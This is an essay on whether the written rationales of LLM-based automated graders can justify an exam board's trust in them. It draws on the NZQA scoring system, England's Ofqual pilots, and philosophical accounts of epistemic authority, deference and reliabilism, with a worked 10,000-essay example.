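# Whether explanations of model reasoning can justify institutional trust in automated graders

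## What automated graders do and what an institution's trust in them involves

An automated grader is a system that assigns a score, grade or verdict to a piece of work. Programs that score essays are decades old. Early ones computed a mark from measurable features such as length and vocabulary, and later ones used neural networks trained on essays marked by people. Many of the newest are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They can mark from written instructions, without training for the particular exam, and can also write out reasons for the mark. AI researchers call a model used this way an "LLM judge" or an "autograder".

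An institution that hands its marking to an automated grader needs some assurance that the marks are right, and the most visible assurance is the reasons the model writes for them. Philosophers, exam regulators and AI researchers have all asked how much assurance those reasons provide. Their answers depend a good deal on how the graders work and on what it means for an organisation, rather than a person, to trust a grader.

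### How a language model marks an essay

Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, give a simple example. They work for Medly AI, a company that runs practice versions of the GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about sixteen. One question asks for a piece of creative writing worth 40 marks. The model receives a one-line instruction to mark the answer using the mark scheme, then the question, the mark scheme and the student's answer. The mark scheme is a rubric, which sets out the criteria and point values a grader must apply. This one gives up to 24 marks for content and organisation and up to 16 for technical accuracy, and a marker decides each score by choosing the level description that best fits the work. Both human examiners who marked one student's story about an unexpected visitor gave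 it 19 out of 40.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study of physics marking, gave the model a worked solution as well, and told it to compare the answer explicitly with that solution and to award marks strictly.

The model then produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose that, when the mark is due, the model gives a probability of 0.5 to 19, 0.3 to 20 and 0.2 to 18. About half of all runs on that essay will produce 19, and the rest will produce 18 or 20. Output that can vary between runs on the same input is called stochastic. As Schroeder and Wood-Doughty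 (2024) stress in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, any one grade is a single draw from the model's distribution.

A grader's output depends on the format the operator sets. Fox and colleagues restricted the models to a single whole number, so their graders gave a mark without reasons. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had models choose the best of five responses to a question and prompted them to give its letter first, then an explanation. That explanation is a rationale, the text in which a grader states reasons for its grade. In this order, the model generates its reasons as a continuation of a verdict it has already written. Other prompts reverse the order, so that the score continues from the reasons. Many current models can also write out lengthy working before they answer, a feature that Fox and colleagues switched off wherever the model allowed it. In all these formats, the model produces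 the rationale by the same process of repeated drawing as the score. The rationale is therefore more text from the model, which is different in kind from a log that a program keeps of its own operations.

Some automated graders produce only scores, without explanations. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) marks a national writing test with a system called Automated Text Scoring. Its core is DeBERTa, a relatively small language model that NZQA's developers trained to output numbers. Dong and Darr (2026) report in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* that it scores four elements (accuracy, content, language and structure) from 0 to 4, each to two decimal places. To get explanations, the developers had to add a second model that writes them.

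### Where institutions use them

The New Zealand test is a live exam, part of what school students need for their national qualification. In May 2025 an earlier scoring model marked more than 55,000 writing assessments, according to NZQA's *AI Marking and Assessment*, and results came out three and a half weeks faster. Human markers also marked 20,128 student responses, over 36% of the total, according to NZQA's *May 2025 Automated text scoring results*. These were responses close to the pass boundary and those where the model had flagged low confidence in its score. Where the two marks differed, the human mark prevailed, as 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) had reported in advance. NZQA's in-house model took over for the first assessment round of 2026, with human markers again re-marking selected scripts without seeing the automated scores.

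England has been more cautious. Its exam regulator, Ofqual, published a working paper in January 2026, *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), and told readers of Tes, a magazine for teachers, that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking". However, fourteen schools piloted AI marking for English practice exams in June and July 2026, using a service described in No More Marking's *Double Marker*. A model ranks the scripts by comparing whole scripts with one another. Teachers, who cannot see the ranking, mark a small sample with the official mark scheme, and the software fits the model's scale to their marks. A senior marker can override any mark that comes from the model.

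In coursework, teachers often use automated graders for feedback but not for grades. Singapore's education ministry lets geography teachers use a tool called Markly, which drafts comments on essays and can also grade them. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) reports that teachers must review, edit or reject its suggestions before a student sees them. One English teacher in a pilot of the tool used it to guide a class through six drafts in three weeks, but turned off the grading feature and graded the final work without AI. Universities also want to reduce their marking workload, although Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which the models gave higher marks than human markers did.

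The work being graded can also come from an AI model. Developers and governments test models by giving them tasks, for instance to find out whether a model could help with a cyber attack, and then need to grade the answers. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that automated graders have come into use because human grading is expensive and slow and the number of tests has grown. It adds that researchers need to check an autograder on the specific task before they use it with confidence. Developers also use rubric-based judges in training, where the judge's score serves as the reward on tasks that have no automatic check. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions this use among recent advances. A model trained on such a judge's scores can pick up the judge's faults.

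### Reliance, trust and two kinds of explanation

All of these institutions rely on a grader to some degree, meaning that they act on its output. Reliance can carry little risk. If a school uses predicted marks to decide which scripts teachers should read first, a wrong prediction only changes the reading order. Trust is reliance that puts more at risk. An authority that fails a student on the strength of a model's mark risks the student's result and its own standing if the mark is wrong. Trust is justified when it rests on good grounds for expecting the grader to serve the relevant aims. The chief aim of an exam is correct grades, though a board may have others, such as speed or equal treatment of candidates.

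Whether a board's trust in a grader is justified depends on its grounds for that trust, not on how accurate the marks turn out to be. If a board adopts a grader because of an impressive sales demonstration and every mark turns out to be right, the board was lucky and its trust was still unjustified. Trust based on excellent grounds can be justified even if the grader performs badly one year.

Justified trust in a grader, as defined here, does not require the grader to have goodwill or even to mean what it says, though talk of trusting a person often implies one or the other. Marchal and colleagues take a similar position on AI systems generally. In line with the reliabilist tradition in philosophy, they hold that a system's outputs can be justified so long as it tracks the truth reliably, even if it does not understand the truth or intend to tell it. They start by observing that nobody has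 the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on others for most of what they know. They treat what justifies extending that dependence to machines as an open question.

A grader's explanation is one candidate, but the word "explanation" can mean two things. The story that got 19 out of 40 might come with a rationale that the ending is abrupt and the vocabulary narrow. Someone could read this as a process explanation, an account of what caused the model to give this grade. It is then correct only if the ending and the vocabulary, rather than something else such as the story's length, brought the mark down to 19. Someone could also read it as a case for the grade, an argument that 19 is the correct mark whatever caused the model to give it. That argument holds only if the ending is abrupt, the vocabulary is narrow, and the mark scheme gives these faults about that much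 weight.

A good justification for a mark need not describe how the model produced it. A rationale might make an excellent case for giving an essay 19 when the model actually responded to the essay's length. "This essay got 19 because it was short" might also be an exact account of the cause, but it does nothing to justify the mark. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, so faithfulness is a virtue only of process explanations.

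In New Zealand's system, one model produces the scores and a separate component, the "LLM Explainer", writes explanations for them. These explanations might make good cases for the scores, but to be faithful they would have to match the workings of a different model. The consultancy ClearPoint reviewed the system for NZQA in autumn 2025, before its first live use. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) describes the Explainer as an "additional assurance layer" that had not yet been thoroughly tested.

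### An exam board and 10,000 essays

Suppose an exam board must decide whether to let a language model mark 10,000 essays, each out of 40 with a pass mark of 20. The model would return a mark and a short rationale for every essay. The board can pay people to check some of them, and a candidate who fails can appeal. The model's low price is attractive. Fox and colleagues found that models cost between $1 and $120 per thousand papers at list prices, so marking all the essays would cost between $10 and $1,200.

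The board is setting a policy for thousands of cases at once, unlike an individual deciding whether to believe a source. A student who asks a chatbot to mark a practice essay can weigh the answer against other evidence, and loses little beyond some revision time if the answer is wrong. A grader's severity is its steady tendency to mark lower or higher than a reference. Suppose 400 of the candidates deserve exactly 20. A human examiner who marks 250 essays, each one mark too low, would wrongly fail about ten of these candidates. A model with the same severity that marked every essay would fail all 400.

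A board also acts through many people, and the evidence is spread among them. In New Zealand, four approvers test each new version of the model and a registry records their approvals, according to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026). Someone else checks the results by hand before they go out. Contracted markers re-mark selected scripts, and outside reviewers examine the statistics. Probably none of these people has all the grounds for trusting the system, so the grounds have to be in a form that one person can pass to another. Unlike a private person, who can know something without being able to say how, an institution has to be able to explain its grounds when someone complains. In its first review, ClearPoint found that NZQA had tested the model but left the results scattered across documents and divisions, and warned that without better documentation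 the authority could not adequately defend its scoring if challenged. By August 2026, NZQA had dealt with most of the recommendations.

The complaints come from people who had no say in choosing the grader and who bear most of the harm when it errs. Candidates in England can challenge their marks, and Ofqual (2026) gives this as part of the reason boards must be able to understand how marks come about.

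### The argument from explanations

It is natural for the board to hope that the rationales will settle the matter. If the model says why it gave each mark, and competent people look over what it says, then surely the board knows enough to go ahead. Ofqual comes close to one side of this thought when it warns that the "fundamental contract of assessment" breaks down where explanations and evidence for marks are unreliable or missing. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

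1. To be justified in relying on a grader, an institution needs grounds for thinking that its grades are right.
2. A grader's explanation of a grade supplies such grounds.
3. It does so because it reports what produced the grade.
4. It does so also because the people who check the grades can tell good explanations from bad ones.

The conclusion is that a board whose grader explains its marks, and whose staff check the explanations, can justifiably rely on those marks.

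The third and fourth premises support the second. If a checker opens the file of a candidate who scored 19 and the rationale is faithful, the checker can see whether the mark came from the rubric's criteria or from something irrelevant, such as length. If the checker can also tell a good explanation from a bad one, they will notice a wrong mark backed by weak reasons, and the candidate will get another reading. Someone who regards the rationale purely as an argument for the grade could drop the third premise and rely on the fourth alone, but catching wrong marks would then depend entirely on the checker's skill.

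The board can look for grounds for trust in two other places. One is disclosed values, which are published statements of what a grader should reward, penalize and risk. A rubric is a partial example. Under New Zealand's, markers are to judge content by what a student says, not how the student says it. A fuller statement would also cover which errors the board prefers, such as whether it would rather pass a candidate who deserves 19 or fail one who deserves 20.

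The other is an evaluation record, the documented results of testing a grader on work whose correct grade was determined independently. Dong and Darr compiled one for New Zealand by comparing the model's scores on 32,406 responses from 2026 with the marks of people who had not seen those scores. Such a record can be compiled even if the grader gives no rationale for its scores. The graders in the GCSE study output only a number, so a board that wanted to use one would have no explanations to check and would have to decide based on its rubric and past marks.

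## Whether a grader's verdict should replace an examiner's own judgment

Suppose the board tests its grader and finds that it is more accurate than the examiners at deciding who passes. An examiner then reads an essay, thinks it clearly passes, and sees that the grader has failed it. The examiner can let the grader's verdict stand, overrule it, or give both judgments some weight. Philosophers discuss the same choice in cases where a patient disagrees with a doctor or a trainee with an instructor, asking what makes someone an epistemic authority and how far others should defer to one. The board needs an answer because it has to give its examiners a rule for such disagreements.

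### Authority and expertise

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you on a subject that its verdict has special weight for what you should believe. Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book set much of the agenda for the current debate, describes an authority as someone who does what you would do if you were more conscientious or better at getting to the truth. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) gives a more detailed definition, in which someone is an authority for you if you correctly believe that they are able and prepared to help you reach some epistemic goal in a domain, such as true belief or understanding, and they have that ability because they are in a substantially better position there than you are. Authority in this sense is specific to a time and a goal.

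Under these conditions, a grader is an authority for examiners only if it outperforms them and they recognise that it does. The gap also has to be substantial. Jäger would not normally count a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, though the gap required varies with the stakes. An update to the model can suddenly end the grader's authority. A grader might also be an authority on what mark an essay deserves without helping a student understand the subject.

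Unlike authority, expertise does not depend on who is asking. Alvin Goldman, whose account Jäger calls the most influential, counts people as experts in a domain if they have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people, and a very substantial number of true ones. Parents can be authorities on elementary algebra for a young child without being experts in it. Similarly, a grader that gets 90% of pass/fail decisions right might be an authority for a new examiner who gets 80% right, but not for a chief examiner who gets 95% right. Even if a vendor proved that its model was an expert marker, that would not show that every examiner should defer to it.

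### The track-record argument

Zagzebski believes that an authority's view should preempt your own reasons. The fact that the authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing it, rather than being weighed alongside them. Jäger splits this thesis into the demands that you adopt the authority's view and that you hold it only because the authority does. Zagzebski does not ask anyone to ignore their own reasons, so an examiner who admired an essay's argument need not forget it. But if the examiner treats the grader as an authority, the argument's quality should no longer affect whether they believe that the essay passes.

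Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, developed the main argument for preemption in his work on authority, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. It has four premises:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than I am.
2. If I adopt its verdict every time, I will be right as often as it is.
3. If I weigh my own reasons against its verdict, I will sometimes depart from it, and I will then be right less often.
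4. My aim is to be right as often as possible.

The conclusion is that I should let the authority's verdict replace my own reasons.

On the second premise, Raz writes that if I follow the authority, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". For the third, Popowicz gives an example in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* in which an authority is 78% confident of a claim that I have reasons to doubt. If I include my doubts, I will end up below 78% however heavily I weight the authority's opinion, and the authority was more likely than I was to have the right figure. On the fourth, Zagzebski accepts that deference involves a loss, because it is also good to have beliefs that reflect all of one's own reasons. She thinks we should choose truth when we cannot have both. An exam board can easily grant this premise, since correct grades are its chief aim.

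Some numbers show how strong the argument is. Suppose that the grader gets 90% of pass/fail decisions right and an examiner gets 80% right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the examiner is no more likely to slip on an essay that the grader gets wrong than on any other. If both of them mark all 10,000 essays, the expected results are:

| | Examiner right | Examiner wrong |
|---|---|---|
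| **Grader right** | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| **Grader wrong** | 800 | 200 |

The grader and the examiner disagree on 2,600 essays, and the grader is right on 1,800, or 69%. If the examiner always defers, 9,000 candidates get the correct result, compared with 8,000 if the examiner always overrides. Deferring would be more accurate even if the errors were not independent, because with these two accuracy rates the grader must be right in at least two thirds of the disagreements. An examiner who feels sure of a pass but sees that the grader has failed the essay should therefore expect to be wrong, absent further information.

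### When overriding pays

The third premise is the weak one, which is why the words "absent any further information" matter. The premise assumes that if the grader is better overall, it is also better on the essays where the examiner chooses to override it. This holds if the examiner picks those essays at random or overrides the grader at every disagreement, but an examiner may know something about where the grader goes wrong.

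Suppose the examiner can recognise a group of 500 essays, 5% of the total, on which the grader is right only 40% of the time. They might be answers that use an unusual but legitimate form. The examiner is right on 80% of them, as on all the others. The grader would give 200 of these candidates the correct result, and the examiner would give 400. If the examiner overrides the grader only on this group, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, which is higher than either would achieve alone.

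The examiner does not have to recognise these essays perfectly. The grader must be right on about 92.6% of the other 9,500 essays to average 90% overall, so each of those the examiner takes over by mistake reduces the expected number of correct results by 0.126. Each essay taken over from the weak group increases it by 0.4. The examiner could take over all 500 essays in the weak group and nearly 1,600 ordinary ones before the benefit disappeared. However, an examiner who overrode the grader whenever they felt confident could easily take over more ordinary essays than that.

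Jäger raises a similar objection to preemption, that authorities are not omniscient, and illustrates it with a story from the philosopher Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully planned a long flight. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly lower and by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński complied, but he could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Defenders of preemption, such as Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, reply that an authority will usually have considered a layperson's reasons. If the layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, they say, the question is no longer in the authority's domain. For example, if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone can look up and check. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose authority over the question even when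 the observer confirmed the prediction.

This dispute changes little for the board, because both sides would let the examiner decide the 500 essays. Constantin and Grundmann could say that the essays lie outside the grader's domain, and their critics could say that the examiner has good reasons to overrule an authority even within its domain. The board needs to know whether anyone can identify those essays.

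Strict preemption has another drawback when the two markers agree. Katherine Dormandy argues that an independent reason of your own can add to the support an authority's opinion gives a belief. The table supports this. When grader and examiner agree, they are right on 7,200 essays out of 7,400, or 97%. An examiner who discarded their own assessment would be only 90% confident in these verdicts, and would also be 90% confident in the disputed ones, where the right figure is 69%. Preemptionists reply that adding your own reasons counts the same evidence twice if the authority has already used them. Jäger doubts that anyone can spell this objection out, but it has some force in marking. If the grader and the examiner were both wrong on 500 essays instead of 200, perhaps because both overrate long essays, they would be right on only 94% of the essays they agreed on.

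An examiner's opinion can therefore be useful to the board even when it should not prevail. The 2,600 disputed essays contain 800 of the grader's 1,000 errors, so a board would find most of the errors by having a senior examiner reread only those essays, about a quarter of the total. It would still have to pay for the first examiner to read every essay.

Preemption is most attractive when the person deferring has little to contribute. Jäger describes moderate critics who accept it when that person is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Popowicz similarly contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with consulting a family doctor. A non-physicist's observations are probably irrelevant to the first conversation, but a patient knows about symptoms the doctor cannot observe directly. An examiner who has read the essay and knows the mark scheme is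 more like the patient.

### Whether a program can be an authority

The calculations so far treat the grader like any other source with a known record, but some philosophers doubt that a program can be an authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out a common argument that language models cannot be authorities because authorities must know or understand much more than novices, knowledge and understanding require beliefs, and language models have no beliefs. Rico Hauswald discussed this argument in a 2025 article, but also noted that people relate to language models much as novices relate to human authorities. That leaves us to deny that models are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the standard view of authority.

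Hauswald changes the standard view so that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of truth strong enough for the user to adopt the view they suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reports that Hauswald supports this with cases where people already defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify. A grader could meet Hauswald's standard by having a good enough record on the kind of essay it is grading.

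Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that high accuracy can make an AI system an expert that people are obliged to rely on. Drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's abilities and character, they argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that they do not show. A notice of the article by Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, *New Publication*, adds that AI can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts". This argument does not change the calculation for essays like those the board has tested, but it is a reason for caution about unusual essays, because a grader that lacks understanding may have matched good marks using methods that fail on new kinds of work.

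Ferrario and his co-authors also argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own work, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority. This idea suits an exam board well, because candidates usually defer to the board rather than to a model. The board's results come from a model together with a mark scheme, examiners and an appeals process, so the whole arrangement could deserve a candidate's deference even if the model alone did not.

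Mizrahi gives two further arguments against Hauswald. One is that language models are "bullshit machines", which is philosophers' term for sources that produce statements without regard to whether they are true. Mizrahi thinks such sources deserve no epistemic respect. Hauswald replied in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, and his question is fair, since people sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no regard for the truth either.

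Mizrahi's other argument is that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says, and a language model cannot. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *The Testimony Gap*, that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. Accountability does not change the odds that a verdict is correct, so an examiner who wants only to know whether an essay deserves a pass could still follow the grader. But the board also issues that verdict to a candidate, and someone has to answer for it. The board can do so by accepting responsibility for every grade it issues. If it instead blamed the model for errors, it would be asking candidates to defer to something that cannot take responsibility for its verdicts.

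People often argue that patients may trust an opaque AI system in the same way they trust a doctor whose reasoning they cannot follow. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) rejects this argument. Boisseau accepts that experts and AI systems are both somewhat opaque, but denies that this makes both of them "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They think that Boisseau's objections fail, and that AI may be a new kind of case in which something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert".

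Majszak and Sartori are right that a source can have authority without being an expert, as the example of the parent teaching algebra shows. But Boisseau's warning still applies to a board that bases its argument on opacity alone. Boards train human examiners, check samples of their marking and can stop using them, so their trust is not blind. If a grader is partly an instrument, the board can also calibrate it in ways no examiner would tolerate, such as having it mark the same 1,000 essays every night.

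Popowicz instead locates authority in a practice, meaning the shared methods that members of a discipline use to answer its questions. An individual has authority by being able to take part in the practice. Kerasidou and Kerasidou used this account in 2026 to argue that medical AI is not an authority, because its scientific method differs from the one that underpins medicine. Someone could similarly argue that a language model is not an authority on marking because it does not mark as examiners do. That difference would matter to the board mainly when the two methods gave different results, which again means on unusual essays.

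Bell doubts that redefining authority does much to solve practical problems. He proposes instead reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, while keeping track of where the two differ. A board could ask how far it would defer to a newly hired marker with the grader's record, then correct for the differences. For example, the grader can make the same mistake on every script, and it cannot explain itself at a hearing and be held to what it said.

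### Deferring by default

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but argues against preemption, in which their verdicts replace a person's own reasons. Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are more serious for AI. Users who have seen a system succeed many times may assume it has already considered everything they know. They also lack the signs that help people notice when a human authority is going wrong, because AI systems "do not exhibit hesitation, self-doubt, or accessible reasoning processes". A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasoning at all.

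The point about missing signs needs some updating for language-model graders, which can produce pages of reasons and statements of doubt. New Zealand's scoring model also flags scripts on which it has low confidence. Examiners now risk being misled by such signs, which is harder to notice than their absence.

In place of preemption, Lange proposes a total evidence view. An authority's output is a strong reason to believe something, and users combine it with their other reasons. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

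- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. An examiner who finds none of the four conditions defers to the grader instead of averaging its verdict with their own. Preemptionists also allow exceptions. Jäger notes that Grundmann lets laypeople reject an authority's claim when other authorities disagree, or when the claim contains a logical mistake or has false implications in another field. The two camps still disagree about whether users may rely on their own evidence about the question, which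 Lange's fourth condition allows.

Lange's rule gives sensible results in the worked example. A disagreement alone does not justify overriding the grader, since an examiner who is right 80% of the time is not comparably reliable to a grader that is right 90% of the time. The 500 difficult essays do justify overriding it, because the examiner has evidence that the grader errs on that kind of work.

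Lange also claims that the rule would slow the loss of human expertise, because people have to stay involved to spot the exceptions, and that it gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. However, few current systems would qualify for deference. Lange requires a system to have sustained accuracy in its domain, a way to keep checking its reliability, and a way for users to detect the exceptions. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close to meeting these standards.

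### Applying the four conditions to 10,000 essays

Lange writes about one user with one question. An exam board has thousands of verdicts and wants to avoid reading every essay, so it has to decide who will look for exceptions and when.

Domain mismatch is the easiest to handle. The board can list the question types and kinds of candidate on which it has tested the grader, and send everything else to examiners before marking starts. The list may have to be narrow, because success on one task may not carry over to another. Some mismatches will appear only once someone reads the work, such as when a candidate asked for a story writes a play.

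Individual examiners are unlikely to notice systematic bias in a grader. If the grader marks every essay one mark too low, an examiner who sees a 19 that should have been a 20 will probably think it reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares many of the grader's marks with independent ones, so checking for it is a job for the board's statisticians. If they find bias, the remedy is usually to correct or withdraw the grader, because overriding marks one at a time would leave most of the errors in place.

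The board could cheaply run a second model to see where it disagrees with the first. If both models were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 1,800 essays, which examiners could then settle, and make the same mistake on only 100. But two language models may well share weaknesses, and the more they share, the more errors will go unnoticed because both models agree. A senior examiner would be a more independent check but could read only a small share of the essays.

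Novel evidence is the hardest condition to apply at scale. Some of it comes from outside the essay, such as a report that the scanner lost a page or that a fire alarm interrupted the exam, and the board can set up a way to submit such reports. But an examiner has to read an essay to see that the grader missed its point. The board saves little if examiners read all 10,000 essays, and if they read only a selection, the rule protects only the candidates in that selection.

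In one such compromise, New Zealand has examiners re-mark borderline scripts, where a small error would change the result, and scripts the model marked with low confidence. This does not help a candidate who deserved to pass but whose script the model placed far below the boundary with high confidence. If the 500 difficult essays in the example were of that kind, examiners would not see most of them, and accuracy would stay close to 90%. The board would also need to have people mark a random sample, identify what the grader's high-confidence mistakes have in common, and write a rule that sends similar essays to an examiner.

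## Whether accuracy is enough or reasons are needed too

Lange's rule for deferring to a grader depends mostly on how often the grader is right and on what kinds of work. A board whose grader outputs only a number, but gets 90% of pass/fail decisions right, could follow the rule without seeing a rationale. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be good enough. On one view, people can justifiably rely on any process that tends to give true results, even if nobody can say how it reaches them, so the board could ignore any rationales. On the other, people also need access to the reasons for the result in front of them, so no record of accuracy could justify the board in using a grader that gives no reasons.

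### Relying on a process nobody can follow

The view that accuracy is enough comes from reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A machine that makes good coffee reliably will probably make a good cup tomorrow, unlike a bad machine that made one by luck, and the drinker does not need to know how the machine works.

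Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations. A large simulation has far more steps than anyone could check, so if justification required checking them, nobody could justifiably believe the results. The grounds for believing them must therefore come from outside the computation. They list four sources: verification and validation, which compare the program with its specification and with the world; robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result; a history of successes and failures with similar methods; and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own and often treat verification and validation as decisive. For a grader, validation would mean comparing its marks with those of good examiners.

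Traditional reliabilists such as Goldman require only that a process be reliable, not that anyone know it is. By that standard, a board that bought an untested grader on the strength of a sales demonstration could be justified in trusting it if the grader happened to be good. Durán and Formanek, in their "computational reliabilism", also require researchers to have reasons for thinking that their methods of checking are reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In essay marking, it soon reaches the examiners whose marks serve as the standard, and the board has to ask how good those marks are.

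Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medicine. If an opaque program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, they argue, medical staff are justified in trusting its doses. They also argue against relying on explanations instead. A second program that explained the first would be opaque too, so staff would need a reason to believe its explanation. The same problem applies to New Zealand's LLM Explainer, which writes reasons for another model's scores. NZQA could test whether the Explainer's accounts are correct, but the tests would then provide the justification.

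London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that accuracy should come first, as it always has in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. Because ranking explainability above accuracy would expose patients to missed diagnoses and needless tests, London calls it "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking."

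That argument is weaker for exams than for medicine. A patient whose headache goes away after taking aspirin has what they wanted. An exam board, however, sets the criteria for marking an essay, and a mark of 19 should mean that the essay met those criteria to a certain degree. The board therefore has an interest in how the mark was reached that the patient does not have in how aspirin works.

### Why a good average may not satisfy

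People who think reasons are needed do not usually deny that accuracy matters. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) treat accuracy as necessary but add further conditions, including that users can inspect, question and contest the basis of an output. They are concerned with one person relying on one output, and they point out that a source can be right on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. If a candidate fails and asks whether the mark was right, the board can reply that 90% of its decisions are, but this tells the candidate very little about their own essay.

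A reliabilist can answer that every fallible process has this problem, including reading reasons. An examiner who finds a rationale convincing will also be right only some of the time. Reasons help with a single essay if they separate right marks from wrong ones better than the overall average does, and whether they do is an empirical question. If they do, the reliabilist can count them as another source of reliability.

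Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, avoids this reply by asking when people may use a system rather than when they may believe its outputs. Institutions have to correct mistakes as well as avoid them, and Buijsman argues that correction usually needs more than an output and an accuracy score. A candidate who agrees with the board about what the essay contains might still dispute the reasoning that led to a mark of 19, but to do that they need to know what the reasoning was.

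Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing an algorithm's output from acting on it. They describe an algorithm that warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the warning and want to keep the baby safe. Similarly, two exam boards could agree that a script has a 60% chance of deserving a pass but disagree about whether to pass it. A more accurate grader would leave fewer scripts in doubt, but the boards would still have to decide how to treat the rest.

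A grader may also have an answer to such questions built in without anyone noticing. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) raise this worry about programs that recommend treatments. If a program recommends chemotherapy, the patient and doctor may be unable to tell whether the recommendation puts a longer life ahead of avoiding pain. They also point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, saying that transparency is unnecessary for trust but elsewhere calling it "necessary, although not sufficient".

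### Which kinds of trust need an explanation

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the kinds of trust that are appropriate to place in AI do not require explainability. Some other kinds plausibly do, but nobody should place them in AI.

In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Philosopher's Zone, Baron distinguishes three kinds of trust. If you ask someone to look after a cat, you might trust them to act out of goodwill or a feeling of obligation, which is reasonable only if you understand something about why they act as they do. Baron thinks current AI systems have no goodwill, so it would be a mistake to trust them in this way however well they explained themselves. The other two kinds are more modest. They are relying on something without constantly questioning it and giving it discretion to make decisions for you. Baron thinks evidence of good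 performance can be enough for these. For example, someone who finds an alien device in a field and learns over time that it recommends recipes they like can reasonably rely on it, even if it is impossible in principle to explain.

Baron claims that people can trust unexplainable AI systems if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Another philosopher, Fan, objects that opacity makes AI systems unfit to be trusted. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron's claim.

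Evidence of accuracy is harder for an exam board to get than for the owner of the recipe device. The owner learns every evening whether dinner was good, but a board that issues 10,000 marks does not learn which ones were wrong, and a candidate who passed by mistake is unlikely to complain. Ten years of use would provide almost no evidence of the grader's accuracy unless someone independently marked some of the same essays. Under Baron's argument, the board can therefore do without explanations only if it pays for regular testing.

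Another account, by Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi, focuses on the resources that checking requires. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary in *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"*, they define trusting a system as relying on it without monitoring it. A board that has examiners re-mark all 10,000 essays relies on its grader very little and does not trust it at all. If it re-marks only 500, it trusts the grader a good deal. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats trust as a property that reliance can have to varying degrees, and connects it with the resources people spend on monitoring.

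On this account, explanations contribute to justified trust only if they give the board good grounds for checking less. Paying examiners to read 10,000 rationales might be cheaper than re-marking the essays, but the board would still be monitoring the grader rather than trusting it. Explanations could help if a study of several hundred rationales showed that the grader applied the mark scheme properly, and the board could then safely re-mark fewer scripts.

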